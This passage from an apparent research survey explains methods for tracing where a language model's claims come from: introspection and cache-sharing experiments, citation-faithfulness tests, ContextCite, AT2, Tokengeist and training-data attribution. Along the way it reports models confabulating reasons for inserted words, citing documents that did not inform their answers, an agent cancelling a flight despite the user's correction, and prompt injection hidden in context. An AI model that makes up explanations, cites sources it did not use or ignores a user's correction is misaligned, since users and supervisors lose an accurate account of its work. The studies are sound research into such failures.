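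The experiments were also limited to models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, simple facts, and one wording of the source question. The researchers kept only eligible runs, in which the model gave the answer and first report they expected for that kind of document. Between 92 and 100 percent of runs qualified in all but one case. With irrelevant facts, about 81 percent of the smaller OLMo model's runs qualified, and the model often refused to answer. This filter makes the effect of an edit easier to see, but "100 percent of eligible reports" therefore measures that effect and not the accuracy of the reports.

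### Words placed in a model's mouth

In a related experiment, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of the model's own answer, then asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

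Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a vector for "bread" to the model's internal state while it read the sentence that came before the inserted reply. To get this vector, he recorded the model's state when asked to talk about bread and subtracted its average state when asked about other words. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason why the word had occurred to it.

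Two controls make a simpler explanation less likely. A vector for a different word did not have the same effect, so the model wasn't just reacting to any disturbance. A vector for the right word didn't have that effect either when Lindsey added it only after the inserted reply. The model seems to have compared the word with what it had been prepared to say earlier. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in several other Claude models.

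In both Lindsey's experiment and the transplants, changing an earlier internal state changed a later report while the transcript stayed the same. Lindsey's vectors were artificial, whereas the transplanted entries came from ordinary runs. But his experiment has a clear right answer, since the model never chose "bread", and the edit made its report false. The edit worked because the report depended on earlier states. Lindsey also stresses that the abilities he found are unreliable and usually fail.

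A model can also respond to its own writing without reporting that it recognises the text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models were more certain about the next token when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. The models could also say when someone had inserted text into their reply, but they used a different mechanism for this, which became active only just before they answered. Signs of recognition in a model's predictions therefore don't show that its explicit reports will be right.

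### Reading another model's cache

Transplants are a laboratory technique, but some systems are designed to let one model read another's cache instead of its text. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) tested whether the receiving model could still distinguish its own information from the other model's.

Two copies of a model, a receiver and its partner, each read a card about choosing a delivery service. In one example, the receiver's card said to prioritise reliability, and the partner's card said to prioritise speed. Only the partner's card mentioned a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then let the receiver read the partner's cache alongside its own, with both caches at the same token positions.

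The receiver gave the right surcharge every time, so it was getting the partner's information. But when Xu asked which priority it had been assigned at the start, it gave the partner's priority in 49.3 percent of answers with Qwen3-4B and 49.1 percent with Llama-3.1-8B. It never did this without the link. Each priority belonged to the receiver as often as to the partner, so a model that ignored whose priority was whose would make this mistake about half the time. The partner's card included the partner's name, and rewriting the card in the third person, as in "Participant Lambda was assigned", hardly reduced the errors.

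A cache encodes each token's position but has no field for its owner. Xu therefore moved the partner's cache to the positions just before the receiver's own, without changing the text. The rate at which the receiver misreported the priority it had been given fell to 5.0 percent in Qwen but only to 43.4 percent in Llama. When asked which priority it was using now, Llama gave the partner's in 5.8 percent of answers, down from 49.5 percent. So it usually answered that it was using its own priority, even though it often misreported which one it had been given.

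Even Qwen had not learned to distinguish its own priority from its partner's. When asked for the partner's priority, it answered correctly in 12.8 percent of cases after the move, down from 17.3 percent before, while Llama fell from 41.0 to 31.5 percent. The move had made both models less likely to mention the partner's priority, even when it was the right answer. When the partner sent a signed text message instead of its cache, neither model ever claimed the partner's priority as its own, and they attributed it correctly in 95.2 and 86.6 percent of answers. The message was also shorter than the cache and came after the receiver's card, so the signature may not be the only reason.

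Xu also asked Qwen whether another participant's memory had been inserted. Qwen answered yes 96.1 percent of the time when the partner's cache was linked with double weight, compared with 1.1 percent without a link. But it also answered yes 93.9 percent of the time in a control where Xu linked a copy of the receiver's own cache, so its answer depended on whether there was a second cache and hardly at all on whose it was. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found something similar in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* when they injected concepts into large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

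Xu tested two small models on an artificial task. The results may not hold for larger models or for the published systems that share caches, some of which add their own ways of separating the sources.

### When a report depends on the past but is still wrong

Lindsey calls a model's description of its internal state accurate if it is true, and grounded if it depends causally on that state. A model that calls itself a transformer may be right only because its developers trained it to say so, in which case the description is accurate but ungrounded.

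The transplants show that source reports depend on states from the time of answering. They don't fully establish grounding in Lindsey's sense, because a report of "context" describes the source the model used, while the trace may record only that a document contained the answer. Suppose a model has the true sentence about Paris in its context in 100 runs but takes the answer from its weights in 40 of them. If the trace records only that the sentence was present, the model will report "context" every time and be wrong 40 times. Its reports would still stay the same if the document were deleted after the model answered, and they would still all change after a transplant from a run about snow.

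Measuring reliability requires cases where the tester knows the right answer, such as Wang and colleagues' tests of inserted text. When they inserted text that went against Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences, the model identified it as foreign in 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on where they put it. It never identified its own text as foreign. With 100 inserted passages and 100 genuine ones, the 35 percent rate would produce 35 answers of "not me", all correct, and 165 answers of "me", of which 65 (39 percent) would be wrong. The model's denials of authorship would therefore be strong evidence and its claims weak evidence.

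These rates don't carry over to other settings. Wang and colleagues raised detection of inserted reasoning to 95 percent with the most effective prompt they tried. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its successful work on programming tasks. A developer who wants to rely on source reports would therefore have to test them with the model, task and wording that users will encounter.

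## Tracing a claim back through documents and earlier turns

A citation is a source report that names a particular document, which a reader can open and check. If the assistant had cited the NASA fact sheet for "3,475 kilometres", the teacher could confirm in seconds that the sheet gives this figure, but she still wouldn't know whether the assistant got it there.

### How evaluators score citations

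Most tests of citations measure whether the cited document supports the statement. Early examples appear in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023) by Rashkin and colleagues, and *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) by Gao and colleagues, which introduced the ALCE benchmark. Evaluators often automate the check with a natural language inference classifier, a model that predicts whether one text implies another.

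*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes two common scores. Citation precision is the share of citations that are correct, and citation recall is the share of statements that have a correct citation. Suppose an answer makes four statements. The first cites one document that supports it, the second cites two that support it, the third cites one that doesn't, and the fourth cites nothing. Three of the four citations are correct, so precision is 75 percent. Two of the four statements have a correct citation, so recall is 50 percent.

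Citation precision can be high even when the citations are of little use. In one of Wallat and colleagues' examples, someone asks how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice", which don't help answer the question, and none on "three months". Even if all five are correct, the reader has no source for the length of the coma.

### Citations added after the fact

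Software can have a model write an answer and then search for documents that agree with it to cite. It can also give the model documents to answer from and run a separate search for citations afterwards. In both designs, the citations cannot reflect how the model reached its answer. In a third design, the model writes the citations itself with the documents in view, and these may or may not reflect which documents it used.

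Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model had the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from its weights and then finds a document that agrees.

A correct citation added after the answer is generated is good enough for the teacher, who only needs to know that the Moon's diameter is right. It is riskier for the airline's chatbot, which could answer from its weights, cite the current refund policy and pass every test of correctness. If the policy then changed, the chatbot might give the outdated answer and cite a page that contradicts it.

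Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model got questions from real users, each with five Wikipedia passages, and wrote answers with citations. The researchers then took a cited phrase from an answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and ran the question again. The phrase alone supported nothing, so they treated a citation to that document as a sign of post-rationalization.

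The model repeated the original statement in 63 to 70 percent of the new runs. How often it cited the altered document depended on the kind of document:

| Document that received the phrase | Share cited for the statement |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57 percent of citations lacking faithfulness, which overstates the result. The model cited 57 percent of the altered documents of one kind, but the experiment does not measure how many of its ordinary citations are unfaithful.

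It also doesn't show that the answers came from the model's weights. The document that originally supported the statement could still be in the context window, so the model might have read the answer there and then added a second citation because the words matched. Matching words can't fully explain the second citations, though, since the model cited random documents containing the same kind of phrase far less often. It may have treated a passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" as weak support. Still, the experiment is good evidence that Command R+ sometimes cited documents that did not inform its answer. Wallat and colleagues tested only this model, and newer models may behave differently.

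### Removing sentences at random

A more direct way to find a contributing source is to remove it and see what happens to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this with many random combinations of sentences. For each combination, they calculate

*f*(**v**) = P(original answer | question, sentences kept by **v**)

**v** is a list with a 1 for each sentence they keep and a 0 for each one they remove. Every sentence has a 50 percent chance of removal. The model doesn't write a new answer. The researchers only measure how probable it finds the original one, and convert this probability to log odds:

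*g*(**v**) = ln[*f*(**v**) / (1 − *f*(**v**))]

The conversion helps because log odds can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. They then fit a linear model that predicts the log odds from the sentences present:

*ĝ*(**v**) = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + ... + *w_d v_d*

The weight *w*₁ is the first sentence's score, *w*₂ is the second's, and so on. The fitting method, Lasso, minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. ContextCite therefore needs few runs. In one example, 32 runs with random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

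#### A case with three sentences

Suppose the café agent's context contains three sentences:

1. The order page gives 12 March for the oven.
2. The owner expects the oven on 12 March.
3. The kitchen walls will be green.

The agent answers that the oven arrives on 12 March. Suppose the probability of this answer is 95 percent if at least one of the first two sentences is present, and 5 percent if neither is. The third sentence makes no difference.

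Removing one sentence at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Without the first, the model still has the second, and the other way round, so the probability stays at 95 percent each time. Random removals sometimes take out both:

| Sentences kept, from the first two | Probability | Log odds | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 95% | 2.94 | 4.42 |
| Only one | 95% | 2.94 | 1.47 |
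| Neither | 5% | −2.94 | −1.47 |

When sentence 1 is present, the log odds are always 2.94. When it is absent, they are 2.94 half the time and −2.94 half the time, which averages 0. Sentence 1's weight is the difference, 2.94. Sentence 2 gets the same weight and sentence 3 gets zero. These weights leave out the penalty, which would shrink them a little. If only sentence 1 had given the date, its weight would have been 5.89, so the two redundant sentences each get half the credit.

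The predictions in the last column are inaccurate because a linear model can't represent "either one is enough". The problem gets worse with more copies. If ten sentences gave the date, each would have a weight of only about 0.01, and random removal would take out all ten in only one of every 1,024 runs on average. With 32 runs, the probability would most likely never fall, so ContextCite would find no source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to perform poorly in such cases, and suggest setting aside some removals to check how well the linear model predicts their effects.

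The scores also don't show whether the two sentences are independent evidence or the owner had read the date on the order page.

#### How well it works

To compare methods, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how much less probable the original statement became. They tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two sets of questions and one set of news summaries. ContextCite, using 32 removals, matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of wording.

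They also tested it on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read. When the attack worked, the sentence with the hidden instruction had the highest score more than 95 percent of the time. A search for supporting sources could miss such a sentence, because an instruction to give a false answer isn't evidence for the answer.

A low score is harder to interpret. If the model could already give the Moon's diameter without the fact sheet, the sheet would score close to zero whether or not the model used it.

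Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example, the context mentions John, then Charlie, and then someone who "sometimes visits San Francisco". Without the sentence about Charlie, the visitor appears to be John.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

ContextCite's 32 removals make each attribution take about 32 times as much compute as writing the answer. Using the model's attention weights for attribution takes less. Every layer has several attention heads. When the model produces a token, each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. Averaging these weights over all heads works for some models but works poorly for others, because many heads attend to text that has little to do with the answer.

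Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn how much to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, gives a sentence *s* the score

score(*s*) = θ₁*A*₁(*s*) + θ₂*A*₂(*s*) + ... + θ_H *A*_H(*s*)

*A*₁(*s*) is the total weight that the first head gives to the tokens of *s*, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θ₁ is the learned coefficient for that head. The sum covers all *H* heads in the model. For example, take a model with only two heads:

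| Sentence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | Score if θ₁ = 0.9 and θ₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order page gives 12 March | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| The walls will be green | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

The plain average picks the sentence about the walls, and the learned coefficients pick the one about the oven.

The coefficients are the values that best predicted the effects of removals in 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals each. Learning them took about 64,000 runs, but this is needed only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. Compared with making 32 removals per answer, learning the coefficients saves computation overall after about 2,000 answers.

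AT2 performed about as well as methods that remove text separately for each answer, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did badly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task. However, AT2 needs access to the model's internals, while ContextCite needs only the probability of the answer.

### Why one pass can stop at the model's own summary

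Both methods can miss a source when the model has already drawn a conclusion from it. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context gives a man's year of birth, and the response states that he was born in 1990 and then that he is 34 years old. Removing the year from the context would make the first statement less probable but might hardly affect the second, because the model can work out his age from what it has just written.

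Long conversations are full of such steps. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe an airline's customer-service agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". These are the main turns behind the claim:

| Turn | Author | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Customer | Gives a user ID |
| 9 | Tool | Returns a record that includes the customer's insurance |
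| 23 | Customer | Gives a health reason for cancelling |
| 24 | Agent | Works out whether the customer is eligible for a refund |
| 27 | Tool | Confirms the cancellation |
| 28 | Agent | Promises the refund |

A single attribution pass scored turn 27 highest and missed turns 3 and 23. Someone who checked turn 27 would learn that the booking had been cancelled, but nothing about the insurance.

The agent had drawn a conclusion from the health reason and the insurance record in turn 24, so by turn 28 it could use that conclusion without going back to either. Removing turn 23 alone would probably change little, just as removing one of the two sentences about the oven changed nothing. Tang and colleagues call this loss of the original source "provenance collapse". The café agent could have the same problem once it had copied the delivery date into a progress summary, because a single pass might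 trace the date to the summary and miss the order page.

Methods other than attention also have this problem. When Tang and colleagues used ContextCite in a single pass, it found 38 to 41 percent of the original sources in one set of conversations and 22 to 28 percent in another.

Models also make less use of text that is far back, which might explain some of these failures. To separate the two explanations, Tang and colleagues compared sources by their distance in turns and by the number of steps between source and claim. In the shorter conversations, a single pass with average attention found 65 percent of sources one step away and within four turns, 30 percent of those equally near but two or three steps away, and 32 percent of those one step away but at least ten turns back. Extra steps therefore matter, but distance also seems to cause a good deal of the loss, more than the emphasis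 on provenance collapse would suggest.

### Tracing one turn at a time

Tokengeist deals with this by repeating the attribution at each step. It works backward from a claim as follows:

1. Score every sentence in the turns before the claim, using a method such as average attention, AT2 or ContextCite. Each turn gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence.
2. Keep the three turns with the highest scores.
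3. If a turn came from the user or the system, stop there, because its content came from outside.
4. If a turn is a tool result, go to the model's turn that made the call, and continue from there. The model didn't write the result, so there are no attention weights from writing it.
5. If the model wrote the turn, treat the whole turn as a new claim and go back to step 1, using only the turns before it.
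6. Stop after eight steps if the trace hasn't already ended.

At the end, Tokengeist removes weak links, keeping a link from a turn only if its score is at least 85 percent of the highest score among that turn's links. If a turn has three links with scores of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.06, the cutoff is 0.085, so Tokengeist keeps the first two and removes the third. Paths that lead to the same earlier turn join there, so the result is a graph.

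In the airline example, the trace goes from the promise in turn 28 to the eligibility decision in turn 24, where it splits. One branch ends at turn 23 because the customer wrote that turn. The other leads to the insurance record in turn 9, then to the call that requested it, and through earlier lookups to the user ID in turn 3. A supervisor can now check the two facts behind the promise, the customer's reason for cancelling and what the record contains about insurance.

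The repetition adds little time with attention-based scoring. On the longer conversations, a trace took a little over a second on one graphics processor, about three to four times as long as a single pass. With ContextCite, which needs 64 runs for every attribution in this setup, a trace took about 70 seconds.

### How many sources the traces recover

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark, MTCABench, with 3,970 claims from 685 conversations in which an agent uses tools. Of the conversations, 109 come from ConFETTI, an existing collection that covers tasks such as travel and banking, and 576 come from TauBench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Each claim has a reference graph of the turns it depends on. The longest path in each graph averages 3.6 steps in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench, with a maximum of 17.

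The main measure is source recall, the share of original sources in the reference graph that a method finds. With average attention, source recall was 11 to 38 percent in a single pass, depending on the model and the collection, and 82 to 94 percent with Tokengeist. These results cover four small open-weight models and 3,592 of the claims, since the researchers used the rest to choose settings. AT2 did about as well as average attention here, although average attention had been unreliable in the tests on single answers.

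Some of the gain might have come from the rule about tool results, which needs no attribution at all. Tang and colleagues checked this by adding the rule to a single pass. With average attention, mean source recall changed as follows:

| Method | ConFETTI | TauBench |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 33.7% | 15.4% |
| Single pass with the tool rule | 52.0% | 16.2% |
| Tokengeist | 91.9% | 86.9% |

The rule helped in the shorter conversations but hardly at all in the longer ones, where nearly all the gain came from repeating the attribution.

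A method that returned every earlier turn would find every source without producing a useful trace, so Tang and colleagues also calculated an F1 score for the links between turns, which falls if a method adds wrong links. On this measure, Tokengeist with average attention reached 70 percent on ConFETTI and 53 percent on TauBench, compared with 38 and 19 percent for a single pass. So Tokengeist usually finds where the information entered the conversation, but often gets part of the route wrong, especially in long conversations.

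### What the reference graphs measure

The reference graphs are uncertain too, because models drew them. Four GPT models separately drew a graph for each claim, and the researchers generally chose one that contained exactly the same turns as at least one other. One researcher settled 52 difficult claims without knowing which model had drawn which graph. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 graphs by the first model and judged 95 percent correct or nearly so. Automatic checks found formal defects in 18.9 percent of that model's graphs, such as quotations missing from the cited turn, but the final selection has no such defects.

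These checks make careless errors less likely, but they don't rule out mistakes that the four models share. Also, the review of 100 graphs covered an earlier version, not the final selection.

The models that drew the graphs also saw only the conversation's text, so they could judge which turns contained the information a claim needed but not which turns the agent had used. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with this standard, not with the agent's internal processes.

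A method can evidently find most of the original sources without any information about how the agent produced its answer. In one comparison, Tokengeist used a scorer that only compares the wording of sentences and has no access to any model's attention. It found 81 percent of the sources in ConFETTI and 77 percent in TauBench, but its links were much worse, with F1 scores of 37 and 15 percent.

### Tracing another model's conversation

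Tokengeist needs only the transcript, so one model can trace a conversation that another wrote. This is useful for models available only through a company's service. In TauBench, for example, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's turns, and the small open-weight models traced them. But the attention weights then come from the small model as it reads the text, and GPT-4.1 may have relied on different turns when writing it.

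Tang and colleagues tested whether this affects their results by having two of the small models rewrite the agent's turns and then trace their own conversations. Tokengeist again did much better than a single pass. On the airline conversations from TauBench, its source recall with average attention was 89 percent for Llama and 91 percent for Qwen, compared with 31 and 27 percent for a single pass. The researchers also checked a sample of turns and confirmed that the attention weights were almost identical whether a model was reading the finished text or writing it.

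This supports using Tokengeist on a model's own output. It doesn't show that one model's trace shows what another model used, because the scores still compare each trace with a reference graph drawn from the text. *AttriBoT* (2024) gives some reason for caution, reporting that when a smaller model stands in for a larger one, its attributions are less faithful to the larger model's.

A stronger test would change the source and rerun the conversation from that point. For example, the customer in turn 23 could say instead that they had changed their mind about travelling, and the test would check whether the agent still promises a refund in turn 28. The later turns have to be rewritten too, because otherwise the agent could repeat the old eligibility decision from them.

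### When the path leads to the wrong instruction

A trace can be accurate even if the claim being traced is a mistake. In one ConFETTI conversation, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrects this to the hotel only. The agent cancels the flight anyway and reports that it has done so. The correct trace for that report leads to the first request, because the agent followed that instruction. The trace doesn't include the correction, which the agent should have followed but didn't.

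Tokengeist is fairly good at finding where such errors began. On claims the benchmark marks as hallucinations, it scored an F1 of 0.66 for finding the source of the error with average attention and 0.16 with a single pass. Both scored below 0.3 for finding the evidence for the correct answer. A supervisor who reads only the traced turns could therefore see a clear request to cancel the flight and conclude that the agent did as it was told.

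The transcript may also lack part of the reason for a claim. The benchmark's conversations don't include the company's policies, so a trace of the refund promise can reach the health reason and the insurance record, but not the rule that such a reason qualifies for a refund. If the software has replaced early turns with a summary, the trace ends at the summary, and anyone who wants the original source needs a separate log.

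With its default settings, Tokengeist also cannot report that a claim has no source in the conversation. It always follows the highest-scoring earlier turn, even if that score is tiny. If the assistant recalled the Moon's diameter from its training, Tokengeist would still trace the figure to some earlier turn.

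## Tracing knowledge to training data

If the assistant recalled the Moon's diameter instead of reading it in the conversation, the figure came from its training data. The teacher would need to know which training documents the model learned it from, but the weights don't list them.

Training software takes a batch of documents, measures how badly the model predicts their tokens, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error:

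new weights = old weights − η × average of ∇*L*(*z*) over the batch

Training on a document *z* changes the model's weights by −η∇*L*(*z*). The loss *L*(*z*) is high when the model finds the document's tokens improbable, the gradient ∇*L*(*z*) gives how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased, and η is a small number that sets the size of the change. Training then continues from the new weights alone, without a record of what each document contributed. If a weight starts at 0 and ends at 0.7, one document may have added 0.9 and another subtracted 0.2, or they may have added 0.5 and 0.2. In a large model, the total change combines the effects of millions or billions of documents.

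### Eight pages that state the same fact

Suppose a toy model stores one number for the Moon's diameter, the log odds that it will answer 3,475 kilometres. The log odds start at −2.5, and each of the eight training pages that give that diameter adds 1.

| Pages left in the training data | Log odds | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.5 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 4.5 | 98.9% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 62% |
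| 2 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 0 | −2.5 | 8% |

Removing any one page lowers the probability by 0.7 percentage points and leaves the answer unchanged, even though the model learned the figure only from these eight pages. Any three of them would have been enough, which gives 56 sufficient sets of three. For a fact that appears on thousands of pages, the number of sufficient sets is enormous.

In real training, the pages contribute less evenly than this. As the model assigns the figure a higher probability, the gradient from each further page shrinks, so the eighth page would add much less than the first. If the developers had shuffled the pages differently, another page would have come first and made the larger change.

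### Estimating the effect of a document

Researchers can't afford to retrain a large model without each document in turn, so they estimate the effect from the finished model. The best-known estimate is the influence function, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017:

influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

- *z* is a training document and *q* is the query, meaning a question together with the model's answer.
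- ∇*L*(*z*) and ∇*L*(*q*) are their gradients at the final weights. If they point the same way, a step that makes the document more probable also makes the answer more probable.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the loss of a document's pull on the weights into a movement of the weights.

At the end of ideal training, the loss gradients of all *n* documents sum to zero. Removing *z* would move the weights by about *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*)/*n*. Multiplying that movement by the query's gradient gives the approximate change in the query's loss. Researchers drop the 1/*n*, which is the same for every document, and use the result as the score for *z*. A positive score means the answer would be less probable without *z*.

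For example, a model might have two weights, with a loss curvature of 4 along the first and 0.5 along the second. The query's gradient is (2, 1), page A's is (2, 0) and page B's is (0, 2). Without the Hessian, A would score 2 × 2 = 4 and B would score 1 × 2 = 2. With it, A scores 4/4 = 1 and B scores 2/0.5 = 4. The rest of the training data strongly constrains the first weight, so removing A would hardly change it.

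Language models don't meet the formula's assumptions, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence*. The formula assumes that the weights are at a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train a model that far. The standard corrections for this change what the formula estimates. Even the exact effect of leaving out one document depends heavily on chance, because two training runs on the same data can give different results.

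#### Approximations for a large model

A model with 8 billion weights would have a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, replaced it with something much smaller. Their method, TrackStar, first compresses each gradient:

*G*(*z*) = *R*^(−1/2) *P* [∇*L*(*z*) / √*V*]

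*V* holds the typical squared size of each weight's gradient, and dividing the gradient by the square root of *V* keeps a few weights from dominating. *P* is a random projection that reduces each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving how similar two gradients are. *R*, used in place of the Hessian, is a matrix of how the compressed gradients vary together. The researchers calculated *R* partly from the test questions, which reduces the effect of wording that many questions share, such as "is located in the following country".

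TrackStar's score is the cosine of the angle between *G*(*z*) and *G*(*q*), so it depends only on their directions. Without this normalization, long irrelevant passages often ranked highly because their gradients were large. Even after compression, the stored gradients for 365 million training passages took up 87 terabytes.

### Influential passages that do not state the fact

Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those passages and asked it to complete 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. For each fact, they retrieved ten passages with TrackStar and ten with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They used another model to judge whether each passage stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage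 and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

For nearly half the facts, none of TrackStar's ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact. The judging model misjudged about one passage in eight, too few to explain the gap between the methods.

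Many of the other passages would have helped the model guess. For the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin, the top passage was about the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, it was about a professor whose first name is also Alemayehu, which might help a model guess that Shumye was Ethiopian. Some passages were noise, such as the podcast about comics that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

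The extra training step measures what a passage would add to the finished model, which can differ from what the passage contributed during training. If the model already knows a fact well, training on another statement of it will barely change the answer's probability, even if the model learned the fact from similar statements. Chang and colleagues suggest that this kind of saturation may explain why supporting passages were less common among the top results for the most frequent facts.

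#### Removing the supporting sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence estimates by retraining. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and identified the facts it had learned. Then they removed every sentence that named both parts of such a fact, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland", and trained a second model on the rest. If either name was fairly rare, they also removed the sentences that mentioned only that name.

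Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent, but many individual answers changed. The first model answered about 660 correctly, and the second got 261 of those wrong, or about 40 percent. The second also answered about 160 correctly that the first had got wrong. The researchers think that removing "Warsaw", for instance, could make it easier to choose "Prague" as the Czech capital. Each model was trained only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Still, the second model answered about 400 of those 660 correctly without the sentences that most obviously taught them.

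Other retraining experiments have had similar results. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited part of a model's training data and repeated that part of the training from a saved checkpoint. They conclude that neither documents that name both terms of a fact nor documents found by a search method fully explain what a model knows. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports that a model still gave many facts correctly in Persian when the Persian sentences that named both subject and object were removed from its training data. Removing the sentences about the subject reduced the number of correct answers more.

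For the 261 facts that seemed to depend on the removed sentences, Sindlinger and colleagues checked which sentences an influence estimate would rank highest. Of the top ten sentences for each fact, 19 percent named both parts of the fact and 66 percent named just one. Sentences that name both are rare, so 19 percent is far better than chance, but most of the top-ranked sentences still didn't state the fact. The rankings also favoured fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because scaling every gradient to the same length gives a single name more weight in a short text.

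### How repetition hides a source

In ordinary training data, nobody knows exactly which documents a model learned a fact from. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by inventing the facts. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returned the same value, so the model could only have learned those values from these documents. They then varied the number of documents per function and measured what share of the true sources each attribution method ranked at the top.

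When each function had one training document, an influence method called TRAK found about 90 percent of the documents. When each function had 50, TRAK found less than 10 percent, and the share found by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 percent. When the researchers added documents that looked like the test questions but described irrelevant functions, TRAK found almost none of the true sources. The keyword search method BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name.

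The researchers traced much of this failure to the way influence methods treat individual tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the usual score averages over all of them. The usual loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well:

∇*L*(usual) = (1 − *p*) × ∇*L*(log odds)

The factor is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the token. If the model has learned a function's value and predicts it with 99 percent probability, the factor is 0.01. For an incidental word that it predicts with 50 percent probability, the factor is 0.5, which is 50 times as large. A token that states a fact therefore counts less as the model learns the fact better.

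Yu, Wang and colleagues therefore removed this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per function, a simple gradient method went from finding 1 percent of the true sources to finding 100 percent. The correction to the loss also helped on real facts. When the researchers deleted the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, factual accuracy fell by 40 percent with the correction and by 8 percent without it. These results are encouraging but come from small training sets and single-token answers.

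The choice of test also affects how influence methods compare with word matching. In *DATE-LM* (2025), Jiao and colleagues consistently corrupted the answers in the training data to make shared words a less reliable guide to the source. Influence methods then did better than BM25, a word-matching method.

### Matching the words

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models together with their training data, so anyone can search the data for a model's words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a tool for this, *OLMoTrace*, which searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

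1. Find the longest stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps those with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain unusual words. An answer of 450 tokens keeps 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
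4. Merge overlapping stretches and excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer as the query.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. It is fast because the researchers sorted every position in the data in advance by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. A single lookup then shows where the longest match must be.

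If the teacher's assistant were an OLMo model and wrote that "the Moon is 3,475 kilometres across", she could use this to open a page containing those words and judge whether it was reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. The model could have produced the sentence without that page if it had learned the figure from tables that say "diameter: 3,475 km", which would not match the sentence's wording. A matching page might also quote a claim in order to reject it.

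Small changes in wording can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but poorly on those of more than 15, because every new name interrupted the match. The short pieces that remained appeared in many documents, and the true source no longer ranked first.

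### Training a model to name its sources

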